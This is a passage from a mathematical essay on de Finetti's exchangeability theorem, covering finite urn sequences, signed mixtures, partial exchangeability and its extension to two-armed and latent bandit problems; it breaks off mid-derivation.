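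Carnap's system had the same defect, because Dirichlet priors are continuous. Jaakko Hintikka and other philosophers repaired it in the 1960s and 1970s by weakening Johnson's postulate so that the predictive probability could also depend on how many different payouts had come up. The prior can then give some weight to the possibility that only one payout will ever appear, some to each pair of payouts, and so on. Wagenmakers and colleagues find the intuition behind this in the ancient Greek physician Galen, who argued that a doctor can't tell from one successful trial whether a medicine works always, usually, half the time or rarely.

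De Finetti had less reason to want such a repair. In his 1931 essay *Probabilism*, he treated the laws of nature as events that people expect "with practical certainty", and thought that they keep all their practical value on this reading. After enough straight wins, Laplace's rule gives practical certainty that any fixed number of further plays will also win. After a million straight wins, for example, the probability that the next thousand plays will all win is about 0.999. The rule gives probability zero only to an endless run of wins, which nobody will ever see. Jeffreys could still point to the case where as many plays lie ahead as behind. After a million straight wins, Laplace's rule gives another million straight wins a probability of about 1/2, and few people who had watched the first million would think even odds fair.

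## A prize draw with a fixed number of tickets: finite sequences

A box holds one winning ticket and one losing ticket. A gambler draws one, keeps it, and then draws the other. The gambler either wins and then loses, or loses and then wins, each with probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable.

No mixture of i.i.d. models gives these probabilities. In a mixture, the probability of two wins is the average of $\theta^2$, which must be zero here because two wins are impossible, so $\theta$ must be 0 for certain. Two losses are also impossible, so the average of $(1-\theta)^2$ must be zero too, and $\theta$ must be 1 for certain, which is a contradiction. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, used this example to explain why the theorem fails for finite sequences.

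### When a win is a reason to leave

In the two-ticket box, a win makes another win less likely, which never happens in a mixture of i.i.d. models. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti’s Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, make the same point for rewards of any size, using the covariance, $E[X_1X_2]-E[X_1]E[X_2]$. In a mixture, the covariance equals the variance of the unknown distribution's mean, so it can't be negative.

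Rewards in a finite exchangeable sequence can have negative covariance, but the length of the sequence limits how negative their correlation can be. If each reward has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$ (their covariance divided by $\sigma^2$), the total of $n$ rewards has variance $n\sigma^2[1+(n-1)\rho]$. A variance can't be negative, so $\rho$ is at least $-1/(n-1)$. The correlation reaches this limit when the gambler knows the total in advance, as when emptying a box with known contents. The limit is −1 for two tickets and −1/9 for ten, and it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

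Now suppose the box has ten tickets, four of them winners. The first draw wins with probability 4/10. After a win, three of the remaining nine tickets are winners, so the probability falls to 3/9. After a loss it rises to 4/9.

This reverses the usual rule about when to switch. Suppose the gambler has two plays and can use each on either the box or a machine known to pay 38 percent of the time. The gambler should draw from the box first, then switch to the machine after a win or draw again after a loss. Compare a slot machine whose payout rate has a beta prior with $a=2$ and $b=3$. Its plays are also exchangeable and the first also has a 4/10 chance of winning, but the chance rises to 1/2 after a win and falls to 1/3 after a loss, so the gambler should stay after a win and switch to the known machine after a loss.

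If a gambler doesn't know how many of the ten tickets are winners, a first win lowers the chance of a second by using up a winning ticket, but also raises it by giving evidence that the box holds more winners. If the gambler thinks 3, 4 or 5 winners are equally likely, a first win lowers the chance of a second from 0.40 to about 0.35. If the equally likely numbers are 1, 4 or 7, it raises the chance to 0.50. With the mean still at 4, the two effects cancel when the gambler's variance for the number of winners is 2.4, which is the variance of the number of wins in ten independent plays, each with a 0.4 chance of winning.

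Such boxes cover every exchangeable belief about a finite number of wins and losses, a result that Kerns and Székely credit to David Kendall.

### How far a finite sequence can be from a mixture

As the urn proof of de Finetti's theorem showed, it hardly matters whether someone puts the tickets back when drawing only a few from a huge box. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, put a bound on the difference. Suppose $n$ observations are exchangeable and each can take $c$ different values. Then some mixture of i.i.d. models lies within a distance of

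$$\frac{2ck}{n}$$

from the distribution of the first $k$ observations. "Distance" here means twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, as Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) spell out in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. It therefore runs from 0 to 2, while many other authors leave out the doubling.

For the first 10 of 1,000 plays that are each won or lost, the bound is $2\times2\times10/1000=0.04$. The gambler's probability for any event in those ten plays, such as "at least seven wins", is therefore within 0.02 of the mixture's. The mixing measure is the gambler's distribution for the share of wins among all 1,000 plays, and the same measure achieves the bound for every $k$.

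If the rewards can take any number of values, the bound becomes $k(k-1)/n$, or 0.09 in the example. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) gives a short argument for it. If we number the tickets and draw ten with replacement, the result has the same distribution as ten draws without replacement, as long as no ticket comes up twice. The probability of a repeat is at most $k(k-1)/2n$, or 0.045, and doubling this gives the bound on the distance. When the tickets are marked only "win" or "lose", a repeat matters less, because drawing one winning ticket twice looks the same as drawing two different winners.

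Diaconis and Freedman also showed that the two rates, $k/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$, can't be improved. However, the constant in the $k/n$ bound can be larger than necessary. For a large box in which half the tickets win, they found that the closest mixture is about $0.48k/n$ away. For 10 draws out of 1,000, that is about 0.005, an eighth of the general bound.

The bound is of little use once the gambler has seen much of the box. With two outcomes, it reaches 2, the largest possible distance, when $k$ is half of $n$. Kerns and Székely complain that it gives little insight even for moderate samples. In their example, any two observations have a correlation of −0.01, so the whole sequence can have at most about 100 observations. For rewards of any kind, the best general bound is close to 1 after 12 observations. For wins and losses it is 0.48, so the probability of an event could be off by as much as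 0.24.

### Extending a sequence

A gambler who plans only ten plays may still think of them as the start of a longer series. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (Konstantopoulos and Yuan, 2015) calls an exchangeable sequence of length $n$ "$N$-extendible" if it has the same distribution as the first $n$ terms of some exchangeable sequence of length $N$. It is infinitely extendible if the longer sequence can be infinite.

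The two draws from the two-ticket box can't be extended to a third. The first two results always differ, so in a longer exchangeable sequence every pair of results would have to differ, which is impossible for three results when each is a win or a loss. Similarly, if the gambler empties any box that holds both kinds of ticket, the sequence of draws can't be extended by even one. The first two draws from the box with four winners among ten tickets can be extended to ten draws but no further, because their correlation of −1/9 is the lowest that ten exchangeable draws can have.

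Liggett, Steif and Tóth state that, by de Finetti's theorem, a finite exchangeable sequence is infinitely extendible if and only if it is a mixture of i.i.d. models. So a gambler with a finite number of plays can speak of an unknown payout rate exactly when the gambler's belief about those plays could be extended to an exchangeable belief about endless plays, even if the extra plays are never made.

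Ruling out negative correlation isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose an organiser has filled a box of three tickets with either no winners or two, and the gambler thinks each equally likely. The first draw wins with probability 1/3, and a win raises the chance of another to 1/2. But three wins are impossible, so in a mixture the average of $\theta^3$ would be zero and no draw could ever win. More generally, a mixture must satisfy

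$$P(\text{one win})\times P(\text{three straight wins})\ \ge\ P(\text{two straight wins})^2,$$

and here the left side is 0 while the right side is 1/36. *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) gives a complete test for wins and losses. It involves computing two matrices from the gambler's probabilities and checking that neither has a negative eigenvalue.

Few exchangeable beliefs about long finite sequences can be extended to endless ones. Wood (1992), in *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability*, calculated the probability that a randomly chosen exchangeable sequence of length $n$ can be the start of an endless exchangeable sequence. If every way of spreading probability over the number of wins is equally likely to be chosen, this probability is 2/3 for two plays, 3/10 for three, about 0.09 for four and about 0.02 for five.

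### Negative weights

Another way to rescue the formula is to let some of the weights on $\theta$ be negative. For the two-ticket box, put a weight of −1/2 on $\theta=0$, 2 on $\theta=1/2$ and −1/2 on $\theta=1$. The weights add up to 1, and they give the correct probabilities:

$$P(11)=2\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac12=0,\qquad P(10)=2\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12.$$

Kerns and Székely proved that every finite exchangeable sequence has an exact representation of this kind, called a signed mixture, whatever values the observations take. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had published the case of two outcomes in 1986, and *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) reports that de Finetti already knew the result. An earlier textbook by Claude Dellacherie and Paul-André Meyer had sketched a proof for numerical observations but called the result "a luxury".

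The weights are useful in proofs, but they don't describe a gambler's uncertainty about a rate, because nobody can have a degree of belief of −1/2 that the machine never pays. The weights also aren't unique. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2014), in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*, give a different set for the same box, with −5/8 on 0 and on 1 and 9/8 on 1/3 and on 2/3. Neither set can be used to predict beyond the draws it was made for, since both give three straight wins a "probability" of −1/4.

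The gambler still has an ordinary unknown quantity to reason about, the number of winning tickets in the box. The draws aren't independent given that number, but anyone could check the number by opening the box.

### Learners whose sequences end

Every real learner stops at some point, so it is fair to ask whether assuming an endless sequence changes anything.

One answer is that the assumption is a harmless idealisation. Someone who will play a slot machine 1,000 times usually has no reason to treat a 1,001st or a millionth play differently. The belief then extends to any number of plays, so the representation holds exactly for the 1,000, even if the owner scraps the machine afterwards.

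The endless sequence also simplifies the mathematics at little cost. De Finetti thought that a hypothesis about a parameter should be one that people could, at least in theory, check by observation, and nobody can observe a limiting frequency. Bassetti (2008), in *Quantitative comparisons between finitary posterior distributions and Bayesian posterior distributions*, therefore compares the limit with the share of wins in the first $N$ plays, which people can observe. After $n$ plays, the gambler's best estimate of that share is

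$$\frac nN\times(\text{share of wins so far})+\frac{N-n}{N}\times(\text{predictive probability of a win}).$$

With 7 wins in 10 plays and a uniform prior, the estimated share of wins across all plays is about 0.683 if there are 20 plays in total and 0.667 if there are 1,000. The estimate of the limiting frequency is also 0.667.

The other answer is that the assumption adds a belief, which is sometimes false. It rules out every case in which a win makes the next win less likely, and some others, such as the box with either no winners or two. A shopper who buys scratch cards from a promotion with a fixed number of prizes may think that order is irrelevant but has no good reason to assume an endless supply. Wood's figures suggest that the extra condition is demanding, but they don't show how often it is wrong, because people don't choose their beliefs at random.

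The difference can also matter to a learning algorithm. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, study learners who choose an action in each of $T$ rounds and try to keep their losses low. An adversary chooses the losses in advance, and the rounds then come in random order, which makes them exchangeable but finite. One algorithm, Birthday-Test, keeps choosing action 1 until a loss from that action either repeats an earlier one or isn't among the values $1/T, 2/T, \dots, 1$. It then switches to an ordinary learning method. If the losses are i.i.d. and $T$ is large, it switches after at most $2\sqrt T$ rounds on average, or 200 rounds out of 10,000. But suppose action 1 has each of the losses $1/T,\dots,1$ exactly once, in random order, and action 2 never has any loss. No loss repeats, so the algorithm never tries action 2, and its losses over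 10,000 rounds add up to about 5,000, when always choosing action 2 would have given a total of zero.

This algorithm is contrived, and Bernasconi and colleagues also give a general method for adapting algorithms designed for i.i.d. losses to finite shuffled sequences. The method repeatedly trains the algorithm on random samples from the losses seen so far. For several standard problems, it lets learners do nearly as well on these sequences as on i.i.d. losses. Bandit problems need a more specialised version because the learner sees only the chosen action's loss.

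So the idealisation seems harmless when the plays don't use anything up, or when the learner sees only a small part of a large supply. But a gambler who has drawn half the tickets from a small box should keep track of what is left.

The gambler can sometimes predict the next draw without choosing between the two answers. Rougier (2015) derives an approximate version of Laplace's rule in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, using finite exchangeability alone, without a parameter or an endless sequence. After 7 wins in 10 draws, the gambler compares how probable 8 wins in 11 draws and 7 wins in 11 draws seemed at the outset. If neither seemed more than 20 percent more probable than the other, Laplace's answer of 8/12 is within 0.10 of the gambler's own predictive probability. The gambler can also use this condition to tell when the rule won't work. For example,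 with four winners among ten tickets, one win in two draws is four times as probable as two wins, and after a first win Laplace's rule gives 2/3 when the right answer is 1/3.

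## Two slot machines, one played at a time: when the theorem covers actions

A gambler with two slot machines, A and B, can rarely treat all the plays as exchangeable. Exchangeability would make a win on A followed by a loss on B as probable as a loss on A followed by a win on B. The same would hold for every longer run of plays, so the gambler would have to regard the machines as identical. In 1938 de Finetti proposed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, which requires symmetry only among trials of the same kind, such as plays on the same machine.

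### One payout rate for each machine

Fortini and Petrone quote de Finetti's example of two coins. Someone who thinks the coins are exactly alike can treat all the tosses as exchangeable, while someone who thinks they have nothing in common will learn nothing about one by tossing the other. If the coins look almost alike, tosses of one are still evidence about the other, but weaker evidence than the other coin's own tosses. Different kinds of trial can also involve the same object, such as one coin tossed by two people or at two temperatures.

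A belief about the two machines is partially exchangeable if reordering A's results among themselves, and B's among themselves, leaves the joint probability unchanged. If both sequences are endless, there is exactly one distribution $Q$ over pairs of payout rates that reproduces the belief. Any particular results with $w_A$ wins and $l_A$ losses on A, and $w_B$ wins and $l_B$ losses on B, have the probability

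$$\int \alpha^{w_A}(1-\alpha)^{l_A}\,\beta^{w_B}(1-\beta)^{l_B}\,dQ(\alpha,\beta).$$

Given the rates $\alpha$ for A and $\beta$ for B, all the plays are independent. For rewards of any size, $Q$ is a distribution over pairs of reward distributions.

The rates themselves can depend on each other. Suppose a gambler thinks that each machine pays either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, and that for each machine the two rates are equally likely. This determines the predictions for each machine on its own, but it leaves open what a win on A says about B:

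| Belief about the two rates | Chance of winning on A after a win on A | Chance of winning on B after a win on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines have the same rate | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| The rates are independent | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| One machine pays 1/4 and the other 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

If one machine is good and the other bad, but you don't know which is which, a win on A makes a win on B less likely. But within a single machine's endless sequence of plays, a win never lowers the chance of another.

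In a classic form of the bandit problem, the gambler knows the two rates but not which machine has which. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses a variant in which both machines pay zero on average and differ only in how much their payouts vary. The gambler eventually becomes certain which machine is which under any policy, even one that never plays B, because every play is evidence about both machines. A gambler who thinks the rates are independent learns nothing more about B after they stop playing it.

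De Finetti's "almost alike" coins lie between these cases. If the gambler assigns probability 0.8 to the machines having the same rate and 0.2 to their rates being different, a win on A raises the chance of winning on B from 0.5 to 0.575. The effect fades once B has a record of its own. After 7 wins in 10 plays of B, one win on A raises the chance of another win on B only from about 0.744 to 0.747. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, treats this as reasoning by analogy and notes that the analogy's influence doesn't last long because it comes only from the prior.

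While the other machines' results still influence predictions for one machine, they can improve those predictions. Fortini and Petrone show that including them never makes the expected squared error larger than it would be using the machine's own results alone. They give the example of several hospitals testing a treatment. If all of them give the same dose, a statistician may think the hospitals' names are irrelevant and treat their success rates as exchangeable too. If the doses differ, it makes more sense to expect similar rates at similar doses.

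### What symmetry within each machine leaves open

A statistician comparing two coins can toss both as often as necessary and write the results in two columns. The theorem for partially exchangeable beliefs applies to both columns. But a gambler in a bandit problem sees only one cell in each row of the reward table.

One could still require the gambler's belief about the whole table to be partially exchangeable. But the gambler would then need opinions about what both machines would pay in the same round, and nobody could settle a bet on that because only one machine is played. This is a demanding requirement if probabilities are betting prices.

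A useful symmetry condition has to compare different lists of actions, because symmetry among each machine's rewards under a fixed list doesn't guarantee that the machine has its own payout rate. Suppose the gambler suspects that the casino watches which machine each visitor plays first. If it is A, both machines pay 3/4 of the time for the rest of the visit, and if it is B, both pay 1/4 of the time. For any given list of actions, the rewards are i.i.d., so reordering either machine's results doesn't change their probability. But machine A has no payout rate of its own, since it pays 3/4 of the time in visits that start with A and 1/4 of the time in visits that start with B.

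### Reordering actions together with rewards

Piermont and Teper (2019), in *Exploration and Correlation*, found such a condition. They start with a family of reward distributions, one for each endless list of actions. Write

$$P_{a_1,\dots,a_n}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

for the gambler's probability of receiving the rewards $x_1,\dots,x_n$ when playing machines $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in that order. The actions are in the subscript because the gambler has no uncertainty about them. The list is settled in advance here, though a policy can also choose the next machine in response to past rewards.

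Piermont and Teper require that later actions don't affect earlier rewards. If two lists begin with the same $n$ actions, the first $n$ rewards must have the same distribution under both. For instance, the gambler can't think that planning to play B tomorrow changes what A is likely to pay today.

A family that meets this requirement contains the same information as a set of predictive probabilities, one for each history and each machine. Let $p(x\mid h,a)$ be the probability that machine $a$ gives reward $x$ after history $h$. With two plays,

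$$P_{a_1,a_2}(x_1,x_2)=p(x_1\mid \varnothing,a_1)\;p(x_2\mid (a_1,x_1),a_2),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty history, and longer lists just add more factors.

A gambler needs only these predictive probabilities to compare policies by their expected rewards. *Plans of Action* (Piermont and Teper, 2016), an earlier version of the work, also showed that the probabilities can be inferred from such comparisons. It listed conditions under which a person who ranks plans of play acts as if maximising expected utility, with future rewards discounted. The ranking then determines the person's predictive probabilities for each machine after every history, but not how probable the person thinks it is that both machines would have paid in the same round. De Finetti measured beliefs by the bets people accept, and this result allows much the same in bandit problems, using the plans people prefer.

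The symmetry condition is across-marginal exchangeability. It requires that

$$P_{a_1,\dots,a_n}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P_{a_{\pi(1)},\dots,a_{\pi(n)}}(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every list of actions and every reordering $\pi$. The rewards move together with the actions that produced them. Winning on A and then losing on B, for someone who plays A first, must be as probable as losing on B and then winning on A, for someone who plays B first.

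The condition holds if machine A always pays and B never does, because playing A and then B is certain to give 1, 0, and playing B and then A is certain to give 0, 1. It fails for the gambler who suspects the casino of watching the first play. This gambler gives two wins probability 9/16 when playing A and then B, but only 1/16 when playing B and then A. The condition should usually also fail for someone who thinks that each play of B adds to a jackpot on A, since playing B first then improves the odds on A.

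Across-marginal exchangeability simplifies the gambler's beliefs roughly as much as ordinary exchangeability does for one machine. Ten plays of two machines that each win or lose can produce 1,048,576 different histories. Under this condition, the probability of the rewards depends only on the numbers of wins and losses on each machine, which have only 286 possible combinations.

### The theorems

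A belief about the table of rewards is exchangeable if reordering whole rows doesn't change its probabilities. Piermont and Teper call it strongly exchangeable if reordering each column separately doesn't change them either. An example is swapping B's results in rounds 1 and 2 while leaving A's in place.

Their first theorem is that the gambler's family of reward distributions satisfies across-marginal exchangeability if and only if some exchangeable belief about the table is consistent with it. "Consistent" means that the belief gives the gambler's own probabilities for the rewards under every list of actions. The second theorem is that, in that case, exactly one consistent belief is strongly exchangeable. The third is that strongly exchangeable beliefs are exactly the mixtures in which all the cells are independent once the machines' reward distributions are known.

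Together these results extend de Finetti's theorem to actions:

$$P_{a_1,\dots,a_n}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int F_{a_1}(x_1)\cdots F_{a_n}(x_n)\,dQ(F_A,F_B).$$

If a gambler thinks that later actions don't affect earlier rewards, and that reordering actions together with their rewards makes no difference, the gambler can speak of each machine's unknown reward distribution. This doesn't require any opinion about the rewards the unplayed machine would have given.

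Strong exchangeability is de Finetti's partial exchangeability applied to the columns of the table. Piermont and Teper suspected that statisticians had already studied it but found no references. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) lists the representation for two such sequences among results that were already classical 25 years earlier. The newer part of Piermont and Teper's work is the step from beliefs about one cell per row to a belief about the whole table.

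**Filling in the table.** The proof constructs the strongly exchangeable belief directly. For example, the event that A pays in rounds 1 and 2 and B pays in round 1 involves three cells of the table. No gambler can see all three, because two are in the same row. But if B's cell moves down to round 3, a gambler who plays A, A, B will see all three. The proof therefore gives the original event the probability $P_{A,A,B}(1,1,1)$.

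The same method works for any event that involves finitely many cells. Across-marginal exchangeability guarantees that the choice of new rows doesn't matter, so playing A, B, A would give the same number. Piermont and Teper then check that these numbers add up as probabilities should. Only one strongly exchangeable belief can fit. Moving cells within a column never changes the probabilities such a belief assigns, so they must match the gambler's own probabilities after the move.

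**Independence within a row.** A strongly exchangeable belief is also exchangeable, so de Finetti's original theorem applies to the rows. They are i.i.d. given some unknown distribution $D$ for a row. Write $D(10)$ for the probability that A pays and B doesn't, and so on. If the first two rows are 11 and 00, swapping B's results turns them into 10 and 01. Strong exchangeability makes these equally probable, both at the start and after any number of earlier rows. As the number of earlier rows grows, the gambler's predictions converge to those of $D$, which gives

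$$D(11)\,D(00)=D(10)\,D(01).$$

The difference between the two sides equals the covariance of the two machines' results within a row. This covariance must be zero, and because each result is either a win or a loss, the two results are then independent within each row.

### Correlation within a round

A bandit problem can involve two kinds of dependence between machines. Their unknown rates may be related, as in the table of beliefs about 1/4 and 3/4. Their results may also be related within a round even when both rates are known, for instance if a power cut stops both from paying.

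Piermont and Teper illustrate the difference with a gambler who thinks that either both machines pay 1/4 of the time or both pay 3/4, with equal probability. Under any list of two actions, the probability of two wins is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\left(\tfrac34\right)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\left(\tfrac14\right)^2=\tfrac5{16},$$

and the probability of a win followed by a loss is 3/16. The first play wins with probability 1/2, so after a win the next play wins with probability 5/8 and loses with probability 3/8. (Piermont and Teper print the joint probabilities 5/16 and 3/16 as if they were the conditional ones.)

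Now suppose that one gambler with this belief thinks the machines always pay in the same rounds, while another thinks they are independent given the rate. They disagree about the table. For example, the probability that both machines pay in both of the first two rounds is 5/16, or about 0.31, for the first gambler and 41/256, or about 0.16, for the second. After a win on A, the first gambler also knows that B would have paid in that round. This doesn't help predict the next play, because B's next result depends only on its rate, so both gamblers give the next play a 5/8 chance of winning, whichever machine they choose.

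By the theorem, any exchangeable belief about an endless table has a strongly exchangeable counterpart that gives the same predictions and ranks all policies the same way. A gambler can therefore ignore correlation within a round when choosing a policy. In an example from the 2016 version, an investor chooses one of two projects each period, and both succeed when the economy is strong and fail when it is weak. If the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak each period, independently of the past, the investor can treat the projects as two unrelated fair coins.

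This conclusion depends on the state of the economy in each period being independent of its state in earlier periods. If a strong period made another more likely, success on one project would be a reason to expect success on both in the next period, and the order of the results would matter. The conclusion also depends on the investor seeing only one project's result per period. Someone who could invest in both at once would care whether they fail together.

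### When there are only two rounds

Correlation between the machines within a round can matter a great deal when the number of rounds is finite. In another of Piermont and Teper's examples, the gambler gains 9 if machine A succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, while machine B gives a gain or loss of 18. The gambler is sure that each machine will succeed in exactly one of two rounds, and considers either round equally likely.

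Suppose the gambler plays A first, stays with A after a success and switches to B after a failure. If A succeeds, the gambler gains 9 and then loses 9, because A must fail next. If A fails and the machines always succeed in the same round, B must succeed next, and the total is −9 + 18 = 9. If A fails and the machines are independent, the gambler is equally likely to gain or lose 18 on B, so the expected total is −9. The policy is therefore worth 9/2 if the machines are perfectly correlated and −9/2 if they are independent. It is optimal for perfectly correlated machines, but the best policy for independent ones is worth 9.

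Each machine in this example is like a box with one winning and one losing ticket, and each round uses up a ticket from both boxes, whichever one the gambler looks into. What B would have paid in round 1 determines what it will pay in round 2, so knowing the unseen cell would be useful. In an endless table, knowing an unseen cell would help predict later rounds only by giving information about the unknown distributions.

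Piermont and Teper mention a less extreme version of the example, in which a machine that succeeded in round 1 succeeds again with probability 4/9, and one that failed succeeds with probability 5/9. The same policy is then worth 1/2 if the machines are perfectly correlated and −1/2 if they are independent. Both versions depend on a success making another success less likely, which is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence.

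The reordering condition is also weaker when there are only two rounds, because it doesn't guarantee that any belief about the table fits. Piermont and Teper have to assume separately that one does. Suppose a gambler thinks that the first play is a toss-up and that the second always gives the same result as the first, except that two plays of B give opposite results. Later actions don't affect earlier rewards, and reordering actions together with their rewards doesn't change the probabilities. But in a table, A's result in round 1 would have to match both results in round 2, and B's result in round 1 would have to match A's in round 2. All four cells would then be equal, although B's two results must differ. This belief can't hold under endless play, because three plays of B can't all differ from one another if each is a win or a loss.

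### Latent bandits

Machine-learning researchers came to the same question through problems with many users. In a latent bandit, a hidden state determines the reward distribution of every arm, and the rewards are independent given that state. The hidden state could be a patient's genetic makeup, which affects how well each of several drugs works, or a reader's taste in news. For a website, the mixing measure may describe how common each taste is among the readers, a more concrete meaning than it has for a lone gambler.

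In *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024) asked what a learner has to assume to treat a decision problem as a latent bandit. They begin with a stateless decision process, a random rule that turns any list of actions into a list of rewards. "Stateless" means the learner's actions don't change an observed situation, such as the position in a board game. In principle, the reward in round 5 can depend on the whole list of actions, including later ones.

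Kausik and colleagues then impose two conditions. The first, exchangeability, is the reordering condition that Piermont and Teper use. The second, coherence, requires that if two lists contain the same actions in rounds $h$ to $k$, the rewards in those rounds must be the same numbers under both lists, not just have the same probabilities. They prove that every stateless decision process with both properties is a latent bandit.

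Their argument for coherence is that taking another action doesn't change the rewards already received. That is hard to dispute, but the condition is stronger. If $h$ and $k$ are both 5, it implies that the reward in round 5 depends only on the action in round 5, not on the four earlier actions. A coherent process is therefore just a table of rewards with one cell for each round and action.

The proof starts with lists that repeat one action forever. Under such a list, the rewards are exchangeable in the ordinary sense, so de Finetti's theorem gives each action its own random reward distribution. The hidden state is the collection of these distributions.

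It remains to show that rewards from different arms are independent given the hidden state. Suppose the gambler plays A once and then B forever, and each play wins or loses. By exchangeability, the probability of winning on both A in round 1 and B in a given later round is the same for every later round. Averaging over more and more of these rounds replaces B's single result with its long-run share of wins, $\beta$. The same step for A replaces its result with its long-run share, $\alpha$. The probability of winning both plays is then the average of $\alpha\beta$, which is what independence given the rates requires. If one machine pays 1/4 of the time and the other 3/4, this average is 3/16, which is the product of the 1/2 chance of winning on A and the 3/8 chance of then winning on B.

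**Why coherence is a separate condition.** Suppose every play pays if the list of actions includes machine B, and none pays otherwise. Reordering a list doesn't change whether it includes B, so the process is exchangeable. But whether A pays in round 1 depends on whether the gambler ever plays B, so A has no reward distribution of its own. Piermont and Teper's requirement about later actions rules out this process too.

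Kausik and colleagues also argue that coherence has to require the rewards themselves to match, not just their probabilities. Their example doesn't satisfy their own definition of exchangeability, but a similar one does. A fair coin is tossed before play begins. If it lands heads, every play pays when the list contains an even number of plays of B, and no play pays when the number is odd. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Every list then gives all wins or all losses with equal probability, so reordering has no effect and the probabilities match across lists. The rewards don't match, because adding one play of B reverses all of them. The process isn't a latent bandit, since no hidden state can give B the same reward distribution in lists with one play of B and in lists with two.

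This failure makes no difference to a gambler, because only one list of actions ever takes place, and the right predictions are the same as for two machines that either both always pay or both never do. Those two machines are a latent bandit. Piermont and Teper's theorem covers this case because its requirement concerns only probabilities. Coherence in the strict sense therefore seems necessary for locating a hidden state inside a given process, but stronger than needed to justify predictions that use one.

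**Contexts.** Many learners know something about each round before they choose, such as a patient's age or the device on which someone reads the news. Kausik and colleagues extend their theorem to these contexts by replacing each action with a context-action pair. Exchangeability means that reordering the pairs together with their rewards does not change the probability of the rewards. The hidden state gives one reward distribution for each pair, so a site with two headlines and two types of device has four distributions. The theorem takes the contexts as given and makes no assumption about how they arise.

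If the context is a precise measurement, such as blood pressure, the same pair may never come up twice. De Finetti noted in 1938 that when kinds vary continuously, predictions will typically be about a new kind and all the evidence will be indirect. The theorem still gives each pair a distribution, but the learner can estimate it only by assuming that similar contexts have similar distributions.

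### How the two results compare

| | Piermont and Teper | Kausik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A reward distribution for each list of actions | A random rule that gives the rewards for every list of actions |
| Link between lists | The same first actions give the same distribution of first rewards | The same action in the same round gives the same reward |
| Symmetry | Reordering actions with their rewards changes no probability | The same |
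| Possible rewards | A finite set | Any real numbers |
| Conclusion | One strongly exchangeable belief about the table fits | Rewards are independent given a hidden state |

Kausik and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to prove a de Finetti theorem for decision processes. Five years earlier, Piermont and Teper had published essentially the same representation for finitely many possible rewards, as a result about an economic agent's beliefs. Kausik and colleagues' theorem also covers contexts and rewards of any size, but it assumes a stronger link between lists of actions. Both results are closely related to de Finetti's 1938 theorem, though neither group seems to have had an easy way to find the other's field.

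Kausik and colleagues also call the approach of Liu, Kuang and Van Roy much more restrictive than their own, because it models a bandit as a table of rewards from the outset, and the rewards in a table can't respond to earlier actions. That is true when the comparison is with stateless decision processes in general, but the theorem applies only to coherent ones, whose rewards can't respond to earlier actions either.

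The theorem still goes beyond applying de Finetti's original result to the rows of a table, because the rows needn't be exchangeable. Piermont and Teper give the example of two fair coins that always match in odd rounds and are independent in even rounds. Swapping an odd row with an even one changes the probabilities, so the rows aren't exchangeable. But someone who sees only one coin per round sees independent fair tosses, whatever the list of actions, so the theorem applies.

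With two machines, unlike with one, a payout rate may not be a long-run frequency in the gambler's own record. If the gambler abandons B after ten plays, the rate $\beta$ is the frequency that would have appeared if the gambler had kept playing it. This seems a minor problem for a follower of de Finetti, since the gambler can go back to B at any time.

Knowing that a hidden state exists also doesn't tell a learner what it looks like. Kausik and colleagues say that estimating a completely general one is hopeless. They assume that expected rewards are a linear function of a few hidden numbers, and their algorithms learn which combinations of numbers matter from short records of earlier users. This works only if whoever chose the actions in those records did so without using the hidden state, which rules out confounding. They tested the method on film ratings.

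*Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2026) addresses the same gap in medicine, where an ordinary bandit algorithm would need far more trials than there are decisions to make for one patient. A latent bandit can learn faster by using what other patients have in common, but only with a good model of the hidden state, and earlier work gave no guidance on how to find one.

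## Choosing the next machine from past rewards

A gambler plays machine A first, stays with it after a win and switches to machine B after a loss. The gambler has a uniform prior for A's payout rate $\alpha$ and is certain that B never pays. The probability of a win and then a loss is the average of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ over all rates, which is 1/6. The probability of a loss and then a win is 0, because the gambler switches to B after a loss. These probabilities differ, so the rewards this gambler receives are not exchangeable.

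Pairing each reward with its action doesn't make the history exchangeable. The history (A, 1), (A, 0) has probability 1/6, but (A, 0), (A, 1) has probability 0, because this gambler never plays A straight after losing on it. The gambler's belief about the machines is still symmetric. Someone with the same belief who had decided to play A twice, whatever happened, would give both orders a probability of 1/6. Piermont and Teper's symmetry condition compares lists of actions that the gambler fixes in advance, so it takes one more step to show that an unknown payout rate can still describe the rewards when past rewards affect the choice of machine.

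### Why the policy cancels

Write $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the probability that the policy gives to machine $a$ after history $h$. If the rates were known to be $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the probability of the history (A, 1), (A, 0), (B, 0) would be a product with two factors for each play, one for the choice and one for the reward:

$$\pi(A\mid\varnothing)\,\alpha\;\cdot\;\pi(A\mid h_1)\,(1-\alpha)\;\cdot\;\pi(B\mid h_2)\,(1-\beta),$$

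where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the histories after one and two plays. The choice factors don't contain $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so they stay outside the integral when the gambler averages over the unknown rates. For any history of $n$ plays,

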